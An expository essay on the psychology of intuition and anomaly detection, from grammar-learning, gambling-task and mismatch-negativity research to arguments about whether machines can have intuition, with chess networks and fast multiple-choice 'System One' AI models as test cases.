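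There is good evidence that people mostly learn fragments. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic grammar learning*, trained some people on whole strings and others only on a list of the letter pairs in those strings. The two groups' later judgments did not differ. In another experiment, people who had studied whole strings rated all but three of the 25 letter pairs they had seen as more familiar than pairs they had not seen. Perruchet and Pacteau also tested how well people detected ungrammatical strings. On a scale where zero means random responding, people scored 22 for strings containing pairs that never occur in the grammar and 7 for strings with legal pairs in illegal places.

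Servan-Schreiber and Anderson found a similar gradient in 1990 after training people on strings split into short chunks. As Shanks and St. John report, the participants accepted 70% of the grammatical strings they had already seen, 50% of strings that put familiar chunks in an illegal order, and 26% of strings that broke up the chunks. They seem to have judged each string by how many of its parts they recognised, which amounts to a rough anomaly score that can be computed without knowing the grammar.

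Some results suggest that people learn a little more than fragments. In one experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, people studied letter strings and then judged sequences of musical tones, some of which followed the same grammar with a tone in place of each letter. The letter pairs could not help them directly, yet they beat chance, though only by about five percentage points. Shanks and St. John suspect that people had noticed a few simple regularities that they could have reported if asked, such as that the first two symbols always differ.

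Defenders of unconscious learning have also questioned the more sensitive tests of awareness. For example, people who see the letters VXT and judge which letter could come next may choose correctly because of knowledge they are not aware of. Shanks and St. John accept that they can't rule this out. But they argue that without such tests, researchers would have only people's free descriptions, and no one could ever show that those descriptions included everything people knew.

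Knowlton and Squire (1996) explain that patients with amnesia have damaged memory for facts and events, so if they learn a grammar normally, that kind of memory can't be necessary for learning it. Amnesic patients have in fact classified strings about as well as healthy people. Shanks and St. John object that a patient may have been fully aware of the letter pairs while studying them and only later forgotten the study session. They are right, but the result still matters here because a person could then react to a mismatch without remembering the experience that taught them what was normal.

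Scott and Dienes, in *The Conscious, the Unconscious, and Familiarity*, instead asked participants to rate how familiar each string felt. The ratings rose with the string's similarity to the training strings, including how common its fragments were. They also predicted whether participants would call the string grammatical, even when participants had no confidence in their answer and believed they were guessing. These participants could report the feeling but did not trust it, which resembles the doctor who senses that something is wrong and is unsure why.

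The argument about awareness may never end. Paul Reber (2013), a different researcher from Arthur Reber, points out that both sides define implicit learning by an absence, either of awareness or of dependence on a particular memory system in the brain, and neither absence can be proved. The measures are also less dependable than the classic result suggests. *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (2024) reports three experiments that used people's response speed to test for grammar learning and did not detect any.

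### Sweating before a bad card

The Iowa gambling task is the main laboratory evidence that people can have a physical warning reaction before they know the reason for it. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, gave players four decks of cards and a loan of play money. Every card paid $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carried a loss. On average, ten cards from a $100 deck carried $1,250 in losses, for a net loss of $250, while ten cards from a $50 deck carried $250 in losses, for a net gain of $250. Players did not know this, nor that the game would stop after 100 cards.

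The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in the five seconds before each choice. After 20 cards, and then after every ten, they asked players what they knew about the game and how they felt about it. On average, players had a hunch about the decks from around the 50th card and could explain the game from around the 80th. But the researchers reported that even before having a hunch, players began to prefer the good decks and to sweat more when about to choose from the bad ones. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, did not sweat in advance and kept choosing badly, some even after working out which decks were bad.

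Antonio Damasio, one of the researchers, explained these results with his somatic marker hypothesis. On this view, experience links possible outcomes to bodily feelings. When a person considers an option that has gone badly before, the feeling returns and acts as what Damasio called an "alarm bell", sometimes without the person noticing.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the open questions had missed much of what players knew. They had 20 students play with the original questions and 20 with a detailed questionnaire. The questionnaire group rated each deck, named the one they would pick if they could use only one, and estimated how much each deck paid, how often it produced a loss and how large the losses were. From these estimates, Maia and McClelland calculated what each player should expect from a deck. For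 example, a player who thought a deck paid $100 per card and lost $250 on half its cards should expect to lose $25 per card on average.

Maia and McClelland also changed the definition of a good choice, counting a choice as good if it came from one of the two decks that had paid that player best up to then. The $100 decks look better at first, and one of them pays out nine times before its first loss, of $1,250. A player who prefers that deck early on is responding sensibly to the results so far.

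By this standard, most players could already identify a good deck at the first set of questions, after 20 cards. At every stage, players' answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their play did. Nearly all players who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. One player chose well several times without giving such figures, but her description of the decks showed that she understood enough to do so. The students who got the original questions appeared to know less, as Bechara and colleagues' players had, although both groups of students played about equally well.

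This removes the strongest reason for thinking that bodily signals came before conscious knowledge. As Maia and McClelland acknowledge, it does not prove that players used that knowledge, since people can work out an answer when asked and still have chosen on some other basis. The questions may also have encouraged more deliberate thought, but the two groups played similarly, which suggests that any such effect was small.

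Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis is mainly that people need an emotional signal to act well on what they know, and that it had never depended on players lacking knowledge. On their account, this is why patients without the signal kept choosing decks they knew to be bad. Maia and McClelland (2005) offered another explanation: the $100 decks start well and then turn bad, so a player has to give up a habit that used to pay, which these patients find difficult. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards so that the $100 decks had no early advantage, patients with this damage played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues think that giving up a habit itself requires an emotional signal to stop. They may be right, but the result from the reordered game is hard to reconcile with a general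 failure of bodily warning.

It is also unclear what triggers the sweating. In the original game, the bad decks' results are both worse on average and more variable. Maia and McClelland describe a version by Tomb and colleagues in which the good decks were the more variable ones. Players then sweated more before choosing from the good decks, but still chose them more often. The sweating may therefore reflect uncertainty or the size of the stakes. Such a signal could prompt someone to pay attention without indicating that anything was wrong.

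Later studies have not confirmed the original timing. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) found that most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and that until then, sweating before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks. In *Go for broke*, Russo (2017) reports a version in which players had to try to lose, which reversed which decks they should avoid. Players learned to do this, but their skin conductance gave no consistent support to Damasio's hypothesis. In *Sweating the small stuff*, Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before choices and success in the game. Sweating therefore accounts for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the variation in success.

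Even that correlation may not be evidence of a warning. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025) point out in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models* that most studies average all of a player's readings. An average can show whether people who sweat more play better, perhaps because they are paying more attention, but not whether a rise in one person's sweating comes before a better choice, as a warning would require. They reanalysed 4,900 choices by 49 players, comparing each reading with that player's own average. Early in the game, a rise of one standard deviation was associated with 14% higher odds of choosing a risky deck. By about the 30th card there was no clear effect.

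Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues consider this compatible with somatic markers, because the body may register risk before the person learns to heed it. But a warning that precedes the risky choice and doesn't prevent it is much weaker than the one Bechara and colleagues described in 1997. The change over the course of the game was also not statistically significant. Reviewers still disagree about the hypothesis. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2025 review, presents emotion as preceding explicit knowledge and contributing to it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, also from 2025, finds the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotional feeling "rather overwhelming".

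### Three words and a missing fourth

The psychologist Kenneth Bowers and his colleagues studied intuition with a task in which people could check their hunches. In 1990 they showed people two sets of three words, only one of which had words that were all associated with a fourth word. People who could not find the fourth word still picked the right set more often than chance. *Personality, Stress, and Intuition* describes a later version in which people saw 136 sets of three words, one at a time, and said whether each had a solution. For example, "goat, pass, green" all go with "mountain", while "spoon, lion, ticket" have nothing in common.

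One explanation is that reading a word partly activates the words associated with it. *Intuitive decision making as a gradual process* describes how activation from three related words converges on a word associated with all three, making that word more available in memory before the person can name it. With unrelated words, the activation spreads and dies away. This explains how the mind could register a link, but not why the person feels it.

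The psychologists Sascha Topolinski and Fritz Strack proposed that the feeling comes from fluency, or how easily the mind processes something. People read linked triads slightly faster, and the unexpected ease gives them a brief pleasant feeling, which they take as a sign that the words belong together. *Is it all about the feeling?* reports that linked triads, besides activating the smiling muscle, relaxed the frowning muscle and a muscle in the forehead, which the researchers took as a sign of familiarity.

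Researchers can mislead people's intuitions by producing a pleasant feeling in some other way, as we would expect if people rely on that feeling to judge. According to *Intuitive Judgments in Depression and the Role of Processing Fluency*, people say more often that a triad is linked after a happy face has flashed up too briefly for them to notice, or when the words are pleasant. Like the faint vibration that made test items seem familiar, this changes the judgment without changing the evidence. One reason a confident hunch can be wrong is that the person feels the ease but doesn't know where it came from.

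These studies concern the sense that things fit. Alarm, the sense that they don't, could plausibly be the same process in reverse, with a break in fluency producing an unpleasant feeling. The triad task does not test this well, because someone who calls "spoon, lion, ticket" unrelated may have felt that something was off or may have felt nothing.

### When reasons make a judgment worse

If people can judge well without knowing their reasons, asking them for reasons might make their judgments worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested this in 1991 by having students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.55 for students who gave no reasons. In a second experiment,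 students who analysed their reasons for choosing courses were less likely to sign up for the ones that previous students had rated highly.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people name whatever is easy to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to match. Maia and McClelland cite related work by Wilson and Richard Nisbett, in which people explained their choices without mentioning what had actually influenced them. The jam result may not carry over to judgments with a right answer, because disagreeing with *Consumer Reports* about jam is not a mistake in the way that missing an infection is. It also doesn't mean that experts should never examine their intuitions. The neonatal nurses identified useful cues when interviewers asked them about cases they had already judged, whereas Wilson and Schooler's students had to give reasons before judging.

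### The brain's response to an odd sound

The clearest physical sign of mismatch detection is a voltage change recorded by electrodes on the scalp. A person hears the same tone repeatedly, and occasionally a different one. Within about a quarter of a second, the different tone produces a more negative voltage than the usual tone. Researchers subtract one response from the other and call the difference mismatch negativity. It appears even when people ignore the sounds while reading or watching a silent film, and in some patients in a coma.

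Part of this difference has nothing to do with expectation. *Measuring the Genuine Mismatch Negativity in the Auditory Multi‐Feature Paradigm*, from January 2026, explains that brain cells respond less and less to a repeated sound. A rare tone reaches cells whose response hasn't weakened, so it would produce a larger response even if the brain had predicted nothing. To correct for this, researchers can play the same tone in a series of many different tones, where it is just as rare but doesn't break a pattern. They call the remaining difference the genuine mismatch negativity.

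The leading explanation of that remainder is predictive coding, the idea mentioned earlier that the brain constantly makes predictions. *An event-related potentials account of brain predictive coding*, a review from June 2026, describes a model with separate layers of cells for the incoming sound, the prediction, the error and the memory of recent sounds. The incoming sound excites the error cells and the prediction inhibits them, so the two cancel out when they match. Any activity left over when they don't match is the error signal.

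*Validating electrical stimulation through the somatosensory system*, also from 2026, separates two quantities that this signal might carry. Surprise measures only how unexpected an event was, while a prediction error also has a direction, such as louder or softer than expected. The fire commander could not explain his prediction errors, but they had a direction, since he found the house too hot and too quiet.

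The brain also responds when an expected sound fails to arrive. This is a cleaner test, because the response cannot be a fresh reaction to a sound. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reported in 2025 that some cells in the brain's hearing area signal when there is less sound than predicted, and that these cells respond to gaps in a regular sequence. The naval commander who noticed the missing radio messages was also reacting to an absence, though a far more complicated one.

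A person who ignores the tones still produces mismatch negativity but feels nothing in particular, so the signal can't be the feeling of alarm. The odd tone is also harmless, so the signal measures anomaly rather than danger. Mancini and Nour (2025), in *If Mismatch Negativity Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*, describe the brain's predictions as a hierarchy that grows more abstract towards the top, as letters make up words and words make up sentences. A change of pitch concerns the lowest levels. A nurse's sense that a baby looks ill would depend on much higher ones, and a normal response to tones is little evidence about those higher levels.

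Some psychiatric researchers treat weaker mismatch negativity as a sign that a patient's brain has trouble updating its beliefs. *Predictive coding in psychopathology*, a review from January 2026, lists this among the cases where what predictive coding leads researchers to expect does not neatly match what they observe. It also asks to what extent predictive coding is a mechanism rather than a new way of describing old findings.

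### Networks that predict what comes next

A person's reaction time can also show what they expect. In a serial reaction time task, a target jumps between positions on a screen and people respond to each jump as fast as they can. *Cognitive Fatigue Facilitates Procedural Sequence Learning* uses a version in which a drawing of a car appears in one of four corners and people touch it. Without their knowing, the corners follow a fixed sequence of 12, which repeats through most of the session. In one late block, the order becomes random. If people slow down there, they had learned something about the sequence.

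One of the sequences in that study was 1-4-2-1-3-2-4-1-3-4-2-3. Someone who remembers only the current corner can gain a little, because 3 follows 1 two times out of three. Remembering two corners is not always enough, because 4-2 leads once to 1 and once to 3. Someone who remembers three corners can tell these cases apart, because 1-4-2 leads to 1 and 3-4-2 leads to 3. So people can speed up well before they know the whole sequence, and they may answer "no" when a researcher asks whether they know it. Shanks and St. John raised this objection to a well-known 1987 study by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, who had counted people as aware only if they could report a complete sequence.

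A simple recurrent network is a small neural network that learns such sequences by predicting the next item, without being given any rules. *A review of computational models of basic rule learning* explains how the network retains information about earlier items. At each step, it copies the activity of its middle layer into a set of context units. At the next step, the middle layer receives both the new item and this copy. Because the copy was shaped by an earlier copy, traces of several past items can influence the prediction. After each prediction, a learning procedure compares it with the actual next item and adjusts the connections to reduce the error.

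Axel Cleeremans and James McClelland compared such a network with people in 1991. Their participants made tens of thousands of responses to a target whose positions mostly followed an artificial grammar but were occasionally random. People gradually came to respond faster to positions the grammar allowed than to those it did not. At first only the most recent positions affected their speed, but with practice they used about three. The network, trained on the same kind of sequence, learned in a similar order. To compare its predictions with people's response times, Cleeremans and McClelland assumed that people respond faster to positions the network predicts more strongly. For a closer match, they also had to add short-lived effects to the network, such as a readiness to repeat a recent response.

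This shows that a system with no stated rules can acquire graded expectations like people's, and that it registers a larger error when something breaks the pattern. It doesn't show that people learn in the same way, because quite different models fit the same sort of data. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* describes a model by Gureckis and Love that has no middle layer. It keeps a list of the last few items and learns which item tends to follow them, and it also predicts human sequence learning well. For artificial grammars, Servan-Schreiber and Anderson's model stores chunks of letters, and its performance correlated with people's at 0.935. Perruchet and Pacteau's model only counts letter pairs, and it matched people's accuracy except that it ignored how strings begin and end.

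Researchers also disagree about what people learn in these tasks. Schwarb and Schumacher (2012) argue in *Generalized lessons about sequence learning* that people learn rules linking each stimulus to a response. If so, a network that learns only the order of positions leaves out something essential, however well it fits the data.

Researchers can separate such models by finding cases where their predictions differ, such as the step from letters to tones. A basic recurrent network has separate input units for each item, so what it learns about the letter M does not help it with middle C, whereas people carry over a little of what they learned. To account for abstract knowledge, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *A Dual Simple Recurrent Network Model for Chunking and Abstract Processes*, joined two networks, one that predicts the items themselves and one that predicts their abstract properties.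 The combined model reproduces human results under several conditions. But the researchers can also vary how much each network contributes, which lets the model fit more possible results and makes its fit to any one of them weaker evidence for the model.

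## Can intuition be mechanised? Arguments and the systems that test them

Simple networks have learned letter strings and sequences without any stated rules. The classic philosophical arguments against mechanical intuition come from a time when most computers followed rules that people had written. Some of these arguments fail once a machine can learn from examples. Others never depended on rules, and chess networks and a new family of fast decision models help show how strong those arguments still are.

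### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi began with faces. As Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues recount in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), he observed that people can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. Police had a kit of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the kit doesn't remove the difficulty. The witness still has to judge whether a drawn nose matches the remembered one, and can't explain that judgment either. In 1966 Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". Applied to machines, the argument runs:

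1. People have skills, such as recognising faces, whose workings they cannot state.
2. If nobody can state how a skill works, nobody can write it down as rules.
3. A machine can do only what someone has written down as rules.
4. So a machine cannot have these skills.

The first two premises are mostly sound, although "cannot state" is sometimes too strong. The neonatal nurses could name many of their cues once interviewers took them through particular cases. Chuma and colleagues call such knowledge contingently tacit, because people can state it when asked a new kind of question. They contrast it with knowledge that disappears when examined, like the skill of Polanyi's pianist, who falters when he focuses on his fingers.

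The third premise is false of any system that learns from examples. Chuma and colleagues describe a commercial face-recognition system in which a processor turns each face into a list of numbers that nobody can interpret. A memory then finds the best-matching stored face by a majority vote among the memory's parts. Nobody had to write down how to recognise a face, so this argument works only against hand-written rules.

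Polanyi had another argument, which is harder to answer by appealing to learning. It starts from the paradox in Plato's *Meno* that someone who knows the answer has no reason to look for it, and someone who doesn't would not recognise it. Polanyi's solution was that the searcher already senses, but can't state, that some scattered facts belong together. On this view, even seeing that there is a problem takes tacit knowledge.

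Herbert Simon replied in 1976 that nothing tacit is needed, because a problem is well posed once we can generate candidate solutions and test them. He and Allen Newell added that the information guiding the search comes from the task and is not mysterious.

Engineers have since built systems of this kind. In the Go program AlphaGo, learned networks judge moves and positions, and the rules of Go determine who has won. AlphaProof learns to write mathematical proofs that a checking program accepts or rejects, and a related system, AlphaProof Nexus, has proved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Chuma and colleagues conclude that Simon was right about the generator and the test. But these systems guide their search with tacit knowledge that their networks have learned and nobody can state as rules of thumb. People also still decide which problems get a test. That matters more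 for the sense of alarm, because the nurse who walked past the newborn noticed a problem that nobody had given her.

### Recognition of stored patterns

Simon also argued that intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory, and that machines can have it because they can store and recognise patterns. His best evidence came from chess. *Intuition as a “trained thing”* (Pedwell, 2023) describes Simon's 1973 study with William Chase, in which expert players looked at a board for five seconds and could then reproduce the position. Simon proposed that a grandmaster sees about half a dozen familiar patterns where a beginner sees 25 pieces, and that each pattern calls up memories of the dangers and moves associated with it.

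In 1987 Simon proposed extracting and cataloguing the cues that experts use so that computers could use them too. Polanyi's objection applies to this plan, because it depended on experts being able to supply the cues. Networks that learn from examples don't need such a catalogue.

An ordinary chess engine searches by trying a move, then the possible replies, then the replies to those, and judging the positions it reaches. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to play without searching. It rated the result of each legal move and played the best one, without working through the opponent's replies. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) explains that such networks learned from positions annotated by Stockfish, a leading chess engine that does search. According to *How Reasoning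 Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Ruoss and colleagues' network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) on the website Lichess.

That rating came from games against people. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that the same program rated only 2299 in a tournament against other engines. The two scales are not directly comparable, but people playing fast games probably punish fewer mistakes than engines do.

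Later networks also stopped comparing moves one by one. BT4, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, takes in the board and chooses a move in a single pass. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) puts it at grandmaster level without search. In the paper's own trial against a person, BT4 won all five games, but this is weaker evidence because the one opponent was rated above 2100 and grandmasters need a rating of 2500.

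*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains how the Leela networks learned their quick judgments from slow search. During training games, the full program explores many continuations from each position and visits promising moves more often. The network then learns to predict, from the board alone, what share of the visits each move received. If the search made 700 of its 1,000 visits to one knight move, the network learns to give that move 70%. This training meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition better than a doctor's experience could, because the rules of chess never change and the network gets a correction for every position.

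Search still adds a great deal, at least for small networks. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a network with 6.3 million parameters was rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Strong human players also combine intuition with search. In *Beyond "Hallucinations"*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) quote the former world champion Magnus Carlsen as saying that he mostly feels the right move immediately, then spends the rest of his time checking it.

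Chess therefore supports Simon's conclusion that learned recognition is enough for very strong play. It doesn't establish that the networks recognise positions as grandmasters do, because a network can play as well as a grandmaster while choosing different moves. The networks may also look ahead internally, since "without search" describes only the program around them. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* found that a Leela network's learned preferences can override its internal look-ahead, so that network does look ahead to some extent.

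Recognition also explains alarm less well than it explains chess moves. The fire commander ordered his crew out after noticing that what he saw matched nothing he knew, without recognising that it was a basement fire. A chess network has no equivalent response, because it returns a move however strange the position is.

### A body in a situation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that the artificial intelligence of his time would fail:

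1. Skilled performance rests on know-how that people have through their bodies and through being in a situation.
2. Rules cannot capture this know-how.
3. Symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols, has only rules.
4. So symbolic AI will fail at skilled performance.

He and his brother Stuart later wrote that experts "respond intuitively to situations in a way that defies logic", a line that Pedwell quotes. Like Polanyi's argument from faces, theirs is only about symbolic AI, so it doesn't apply to learning systems. A stronger version doesn't rely on a claim about rules and holds that no machine can be skilled without a body and a situation. BT4 is a counterexample because it has neither but plays chess extremely well.

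But chess is an easy case because the network receives everything that matters on the board. The experienced nurse noticed her cues because she was standing by the incubator. A machine could use those cues only if a person or a sensor recorded them, and people don't record cues they don't know matter. So the stronger version is valid as a warning about missing inputs, though better sensors could supply some of them.

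The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished bodily tacit knowledge from other kinds. He thought machines could reproduce physical skills, such as balancing on a bicycle, because physicists can state the rule for balancing even though cyclists can't. In 2010 he thought that machines would not, for the foreseeable future, acquire knowledge that belongs to a whole society. That forecast now looks less likely to hold, because language models learn from a large part of what societies have written.

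### Six features and a living mind

In *Can AI have intuition?*, Bas and Dörfler (2024) answer no. They open by quoting the historian Theodore Roszak, who wrote in 1986 that interpretation belongs only to a living mind, as birth belongs only to a living body. If intuition involves interpretation, and a machine is not a living mind, a machine cannot have it.

Learning from examples doesn't weaken this argument, because the argument doesn't depend on rules. Its weak point is the comparison with birth. Birth needs a body by definition, but the two sides disagree about whether interpretation needs a living mind, so the comparison assumes the answer. Someone could defend the premise on other grounds, for example by arguing that nothing has meaning for a system without experience, but then no test of the machine's judgments could count for or against it.

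Bas and Dörfler mainly argue that AI lacks all six features that they say scholars use to define intuition: intuition is rapid, alogical, tacit, holistic, spontaneous, and accompanied by a sense of certainty.

Their reasons for the first three concern steps. They argue that a computer carries out its steps very fast while intuition skips them, that a computer must connect each step to the next while intuition leaps, and that people could in principle work out what a computer did while nobody understands the leap. These contrasts compare what a person can report with what a machine physically does. People report no steps, but their brains still do a lot of work, as the experiments on word triads and odd sounds suggest. The third contrast also has a strange consequence, because if a judgment is tacit only while nobody understands how it comes about, people would lose their intuition once neuroscientists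 explained it.

Bas and Dörfler also argue that AI works only with details, and that a sum of details is not the whole picture. This describes a model that counts letter pairs, but it is less convincing for networks that process each part of an input in the context of the rest.

Certainty and spontaneity are harder to account for if one argues that machines can have intuition. Bas and Dörfler think that certainty makes sense only for something that can also doubt, and a system's reporting a probability of 50% is not evidence that it feels doubt. They add that AI cannot start processing without a command, whereas intuitions arrive unbidden. Taken literally, this claim is weak, because a monitoring program can run for years after a single command, though somebody still has to decide what it monitors.

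Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton took almost the opposite view in his Nobel lecture, saying that AI models human intuition better than it models human reasoning. They agree, noting that language models are fast, associative and opaque, but they call the comparison a metaphor. Hinton's view of AI's reasoning is less convincing now that machines solve open mathematical problems. His view of its intuition is compatible with much of what Bas and Dörfler hold, because they are arguing about what intuition is, while he is describing what the systems are good at.

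### Fast verdicts without written reasoning

In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI released Jev, which it called the first System One model, after Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. A program sends Jev a description of a situation and a question with a fixed set of possible answers. Jev returns a probability for each answer and writes no text. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds. Almeida, the company's founder, also claims that Jev "can't hallucinate". This is true only in that Jev cannot give an answer outside the set, and it can still choose the wrong one. By October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a community index was tracking more than 170 such models.

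TypeSafe has not published Jev's design, but *Bongard* (Ding, Jin and Ji, 2026) describes an open model of the same type in detail. The name comes from Bongard problems, visual puzzles in which a hidden rule separates two sets of figures.

Bongard has three parts. An encoder reads the description of the situation together with the instructions for the questions. It turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words both before and after it. A decoder then takes each question separately, along with its possible answers, and draws on the encoder's reading. Finally, a small unit called the judgment head scores each answer:

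score of answer *i* = *w* · *h*ᵢ + (*A* *h*ᵢ) · (*B* *g*) / 16

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of numbers the decoder has produced by the end of answer *i*, and *g* is the list it has produced by the end of the whole question. The values of *w*, *A* and *B* are learned in training. A dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. The first term scores the answer based on what the decoder has read so far, and the second measures how well the answer fits the question once the decoder has read all the alternatives.

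The head converts scores to probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The encoder reads the situation only once, so 32 questions about it take 221 milliseconds.

To test whether the two-way reading matters, Ding and colleagues stopped the encoder in a smaller model from using later words to interpret earlier ones. Accuracy fell from 69.8% to 64.6%. Altering a relevant fact had always moved the model's probability in the right direction, but after the change it did so only 71% of the time. The model did worse when it could no longer read each detail in light of the whole, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI works only with details.

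The researchers trained Bongard in three stages:

1. **Judgments with known answers.** The model practised on 27 million judgments. Some came from programs that created small artificial worlds and computed the right answer. These included pairs of cases in which changing a relevant fact changed the answer and changing an irrelevant one did not.
2. **The same content in different forms.** The researchers paired, for example, a search query with a passage that answers it, or an image with a description of its content. The model learned to make its internal summaries of a pair more alike than its summaries of unrelated items.
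3. **Consequences of actions.** In 29 simulated environments, including games and business simulations, the researchers tried every legal action in a situation. They recorded how often each outcome followed, or calculated it exactly, and the model learned to predict those frequencies.

The second stage raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% on 14,606 rephrased questions that Ding and colleagues had kept out of training. The model's success on negated versions of questions rose from 44.8% to 71.1%, so before this stage it could often answer a question correctly but get the negated version wrong. The stage also made the model more overconfident. It included more ordinary training as well as the pairing, so the pairing alone does not account for the gain. In a short controlled comparison, the pairing changed the model's internal summaries, but Ding and colleagues have not yet shown that it improves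 decisions.

The third stage raised accuracy on questions about the outcomes of actions from 50.6% to 64.8%. Its scoring rule gives the lowest average penalty when the model's stated probability matches the actual success rate. If an action succeeds 70% of the time and the model gives success a probability of *q*, the average penalty is −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*), which is 0.61 at *q* = 0.7 and 0.76 at *q* = 0.9. Rewarding the model only for being right would push it towards certainty. Like the chess networks, Bongard got abundant practice with immediate feedback. However, the test questions came from the same environments as the training, and Ding and colleagues have not directly tested Bongard's judgment of consequences in unfamiliar ones.

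On DecisionBench, a public test of 23,900 decisions, the finished Bongard model was right 78.05% of the time and ranked fourth of 61 systems. Jev scored 72.0%. Bongard was also better calibrated, with stated confidence that differed from its accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with about 13 for Jev. *System One Models for Wireless Decision-Making* (2026) explains that calibration needs a separate test because a model's probabilities can add up to 100% without matching how often it is right.

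*SO-Arena* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 other models on 2,919 tasks. The best System One models scored about ten points below GPT-6 Luna, a model that reasons before it answers. They matched Luna at recognising sentiment and on everyday knowledge, but fell far behind in mathematics. Letting one small model reason first raised its mathematics score from 50.8 to 92.5. Similarly, people can tell at a glance whether a review is hostile but need to work through a long calculation.

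Changing situations were harder for Jev than fixed ones. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) found it 95–99% accurate on several tests that depend on the gist of a short text. They also tested it on text-based games, where it had to choose one action after another. It completed 35% of the unseen tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. In FrozenLake, where the player must cross ice without falling into holes, it almost never moved away from the goal to avoid a hole.

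Jev also often repeated actions right after they had no effect. The fire commander also tried again when his water did not work as expected, but the failure was one of the signs that led him to leave. Jev's difficulty somewhat supports Dreyfus's emphasis on being in a situation, though it may reflect the limits of models that answer without reasoning more than the limits of machines in general.

The System One results show that a machine can reach many correct verdicts quickly and without written steps, which meets the outward part of the definition of intuition. They are weaker evidence that it reaches the same verdicts as people, because benchmarks compare a model's answers with reference labels. A score of 78% doesn't show whether the model and a person would make mistakes on the same cases.

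### Noticing what nobody listed

A doctor who senses that something is wrong has usually not received a list of possible answers. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, build an argument on this kind of difference:

1. People can be stopped by something that matters even when they are not looking for it.
2. Nobody can codify this sensitivity.
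3. An AI system responds only to the kinds of factor that its coding or training covers.
4. So an AI system lacks this sensitivity.

In their example from war, a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target, but a human soldier may hesitate on seeing that the enemy is bathing or enjoying the sunshine.

To support the second premise, Wood and Rebera argue that people would probably have built this sensitivity into machines already if they could codify it. Like the argument from faces, this ignores what machines can learn without anyone codifying it. Wood and Rebera themselves hold that people acquire good judgment more through practice than through rules. They answer that no training could cover every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, which is true, but also true of a soldier's experience.

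The first premise is plausible but needs numbers. Wood and Rebera don't count how often people stop when they should, or how often they carry on. The Flemish doctors judged six seriously ill children not to be severely ill, and had no sense of alarm about four of them.

A narrower argument still holds for systems whose outputs someone has fixed in advance. A network that can answer only "target" or "not a target" cannot report that the soldier is bathing. The same is true of System One models. Bongard can give only the answers offered in the request, and Ding and colleagues present this as a strength because software can rely on the form of the answer.

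Designers can partly work around this by adding a "none of these" answer. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev this option in a test of routing customer requests. Jev chose it for 77.6% of the requests that fit no other category, and 94.1% of the requests for which it chose that option did belong there. When researchers withheld the photo that a question depended on, Bongard chose "unknown" for 102 of 103 questions.

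Other results are less encouraging. Li and colleagues showed models each question twice, once with the correct answer removed, and obtained each model's estimate of whether a correct answer was present. The AUROC of these estimates ranged from near chance to about 0.9, and some models that scored well overall did poorly. *Commit or Abstain?* cites work in which Jev's confidence stayed high even when it had no relevant information. Bongard tends to accept a wrong worked solution as correct, which is a serious weakness in a system meant to notice mistakes.

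In all of these tests, somebody had decided in advance to check for a missing answer, missing information or a mistake, whereas the nurse had not decided to check that baby. An engineer could set up a system that puts the question "is anything wrong here?" to a model for every incoming record, with no further prompting needed. People may do something similar, since the brain registers an odd tone even while a person is reading. If so, unprompted alarm is an engineering problem rather than an ability unique to people. The accuracy scores of Jev and Bongard don't settle this, because they come from specific questions, and a model that checks every record could raise too many false alarms to be useful.

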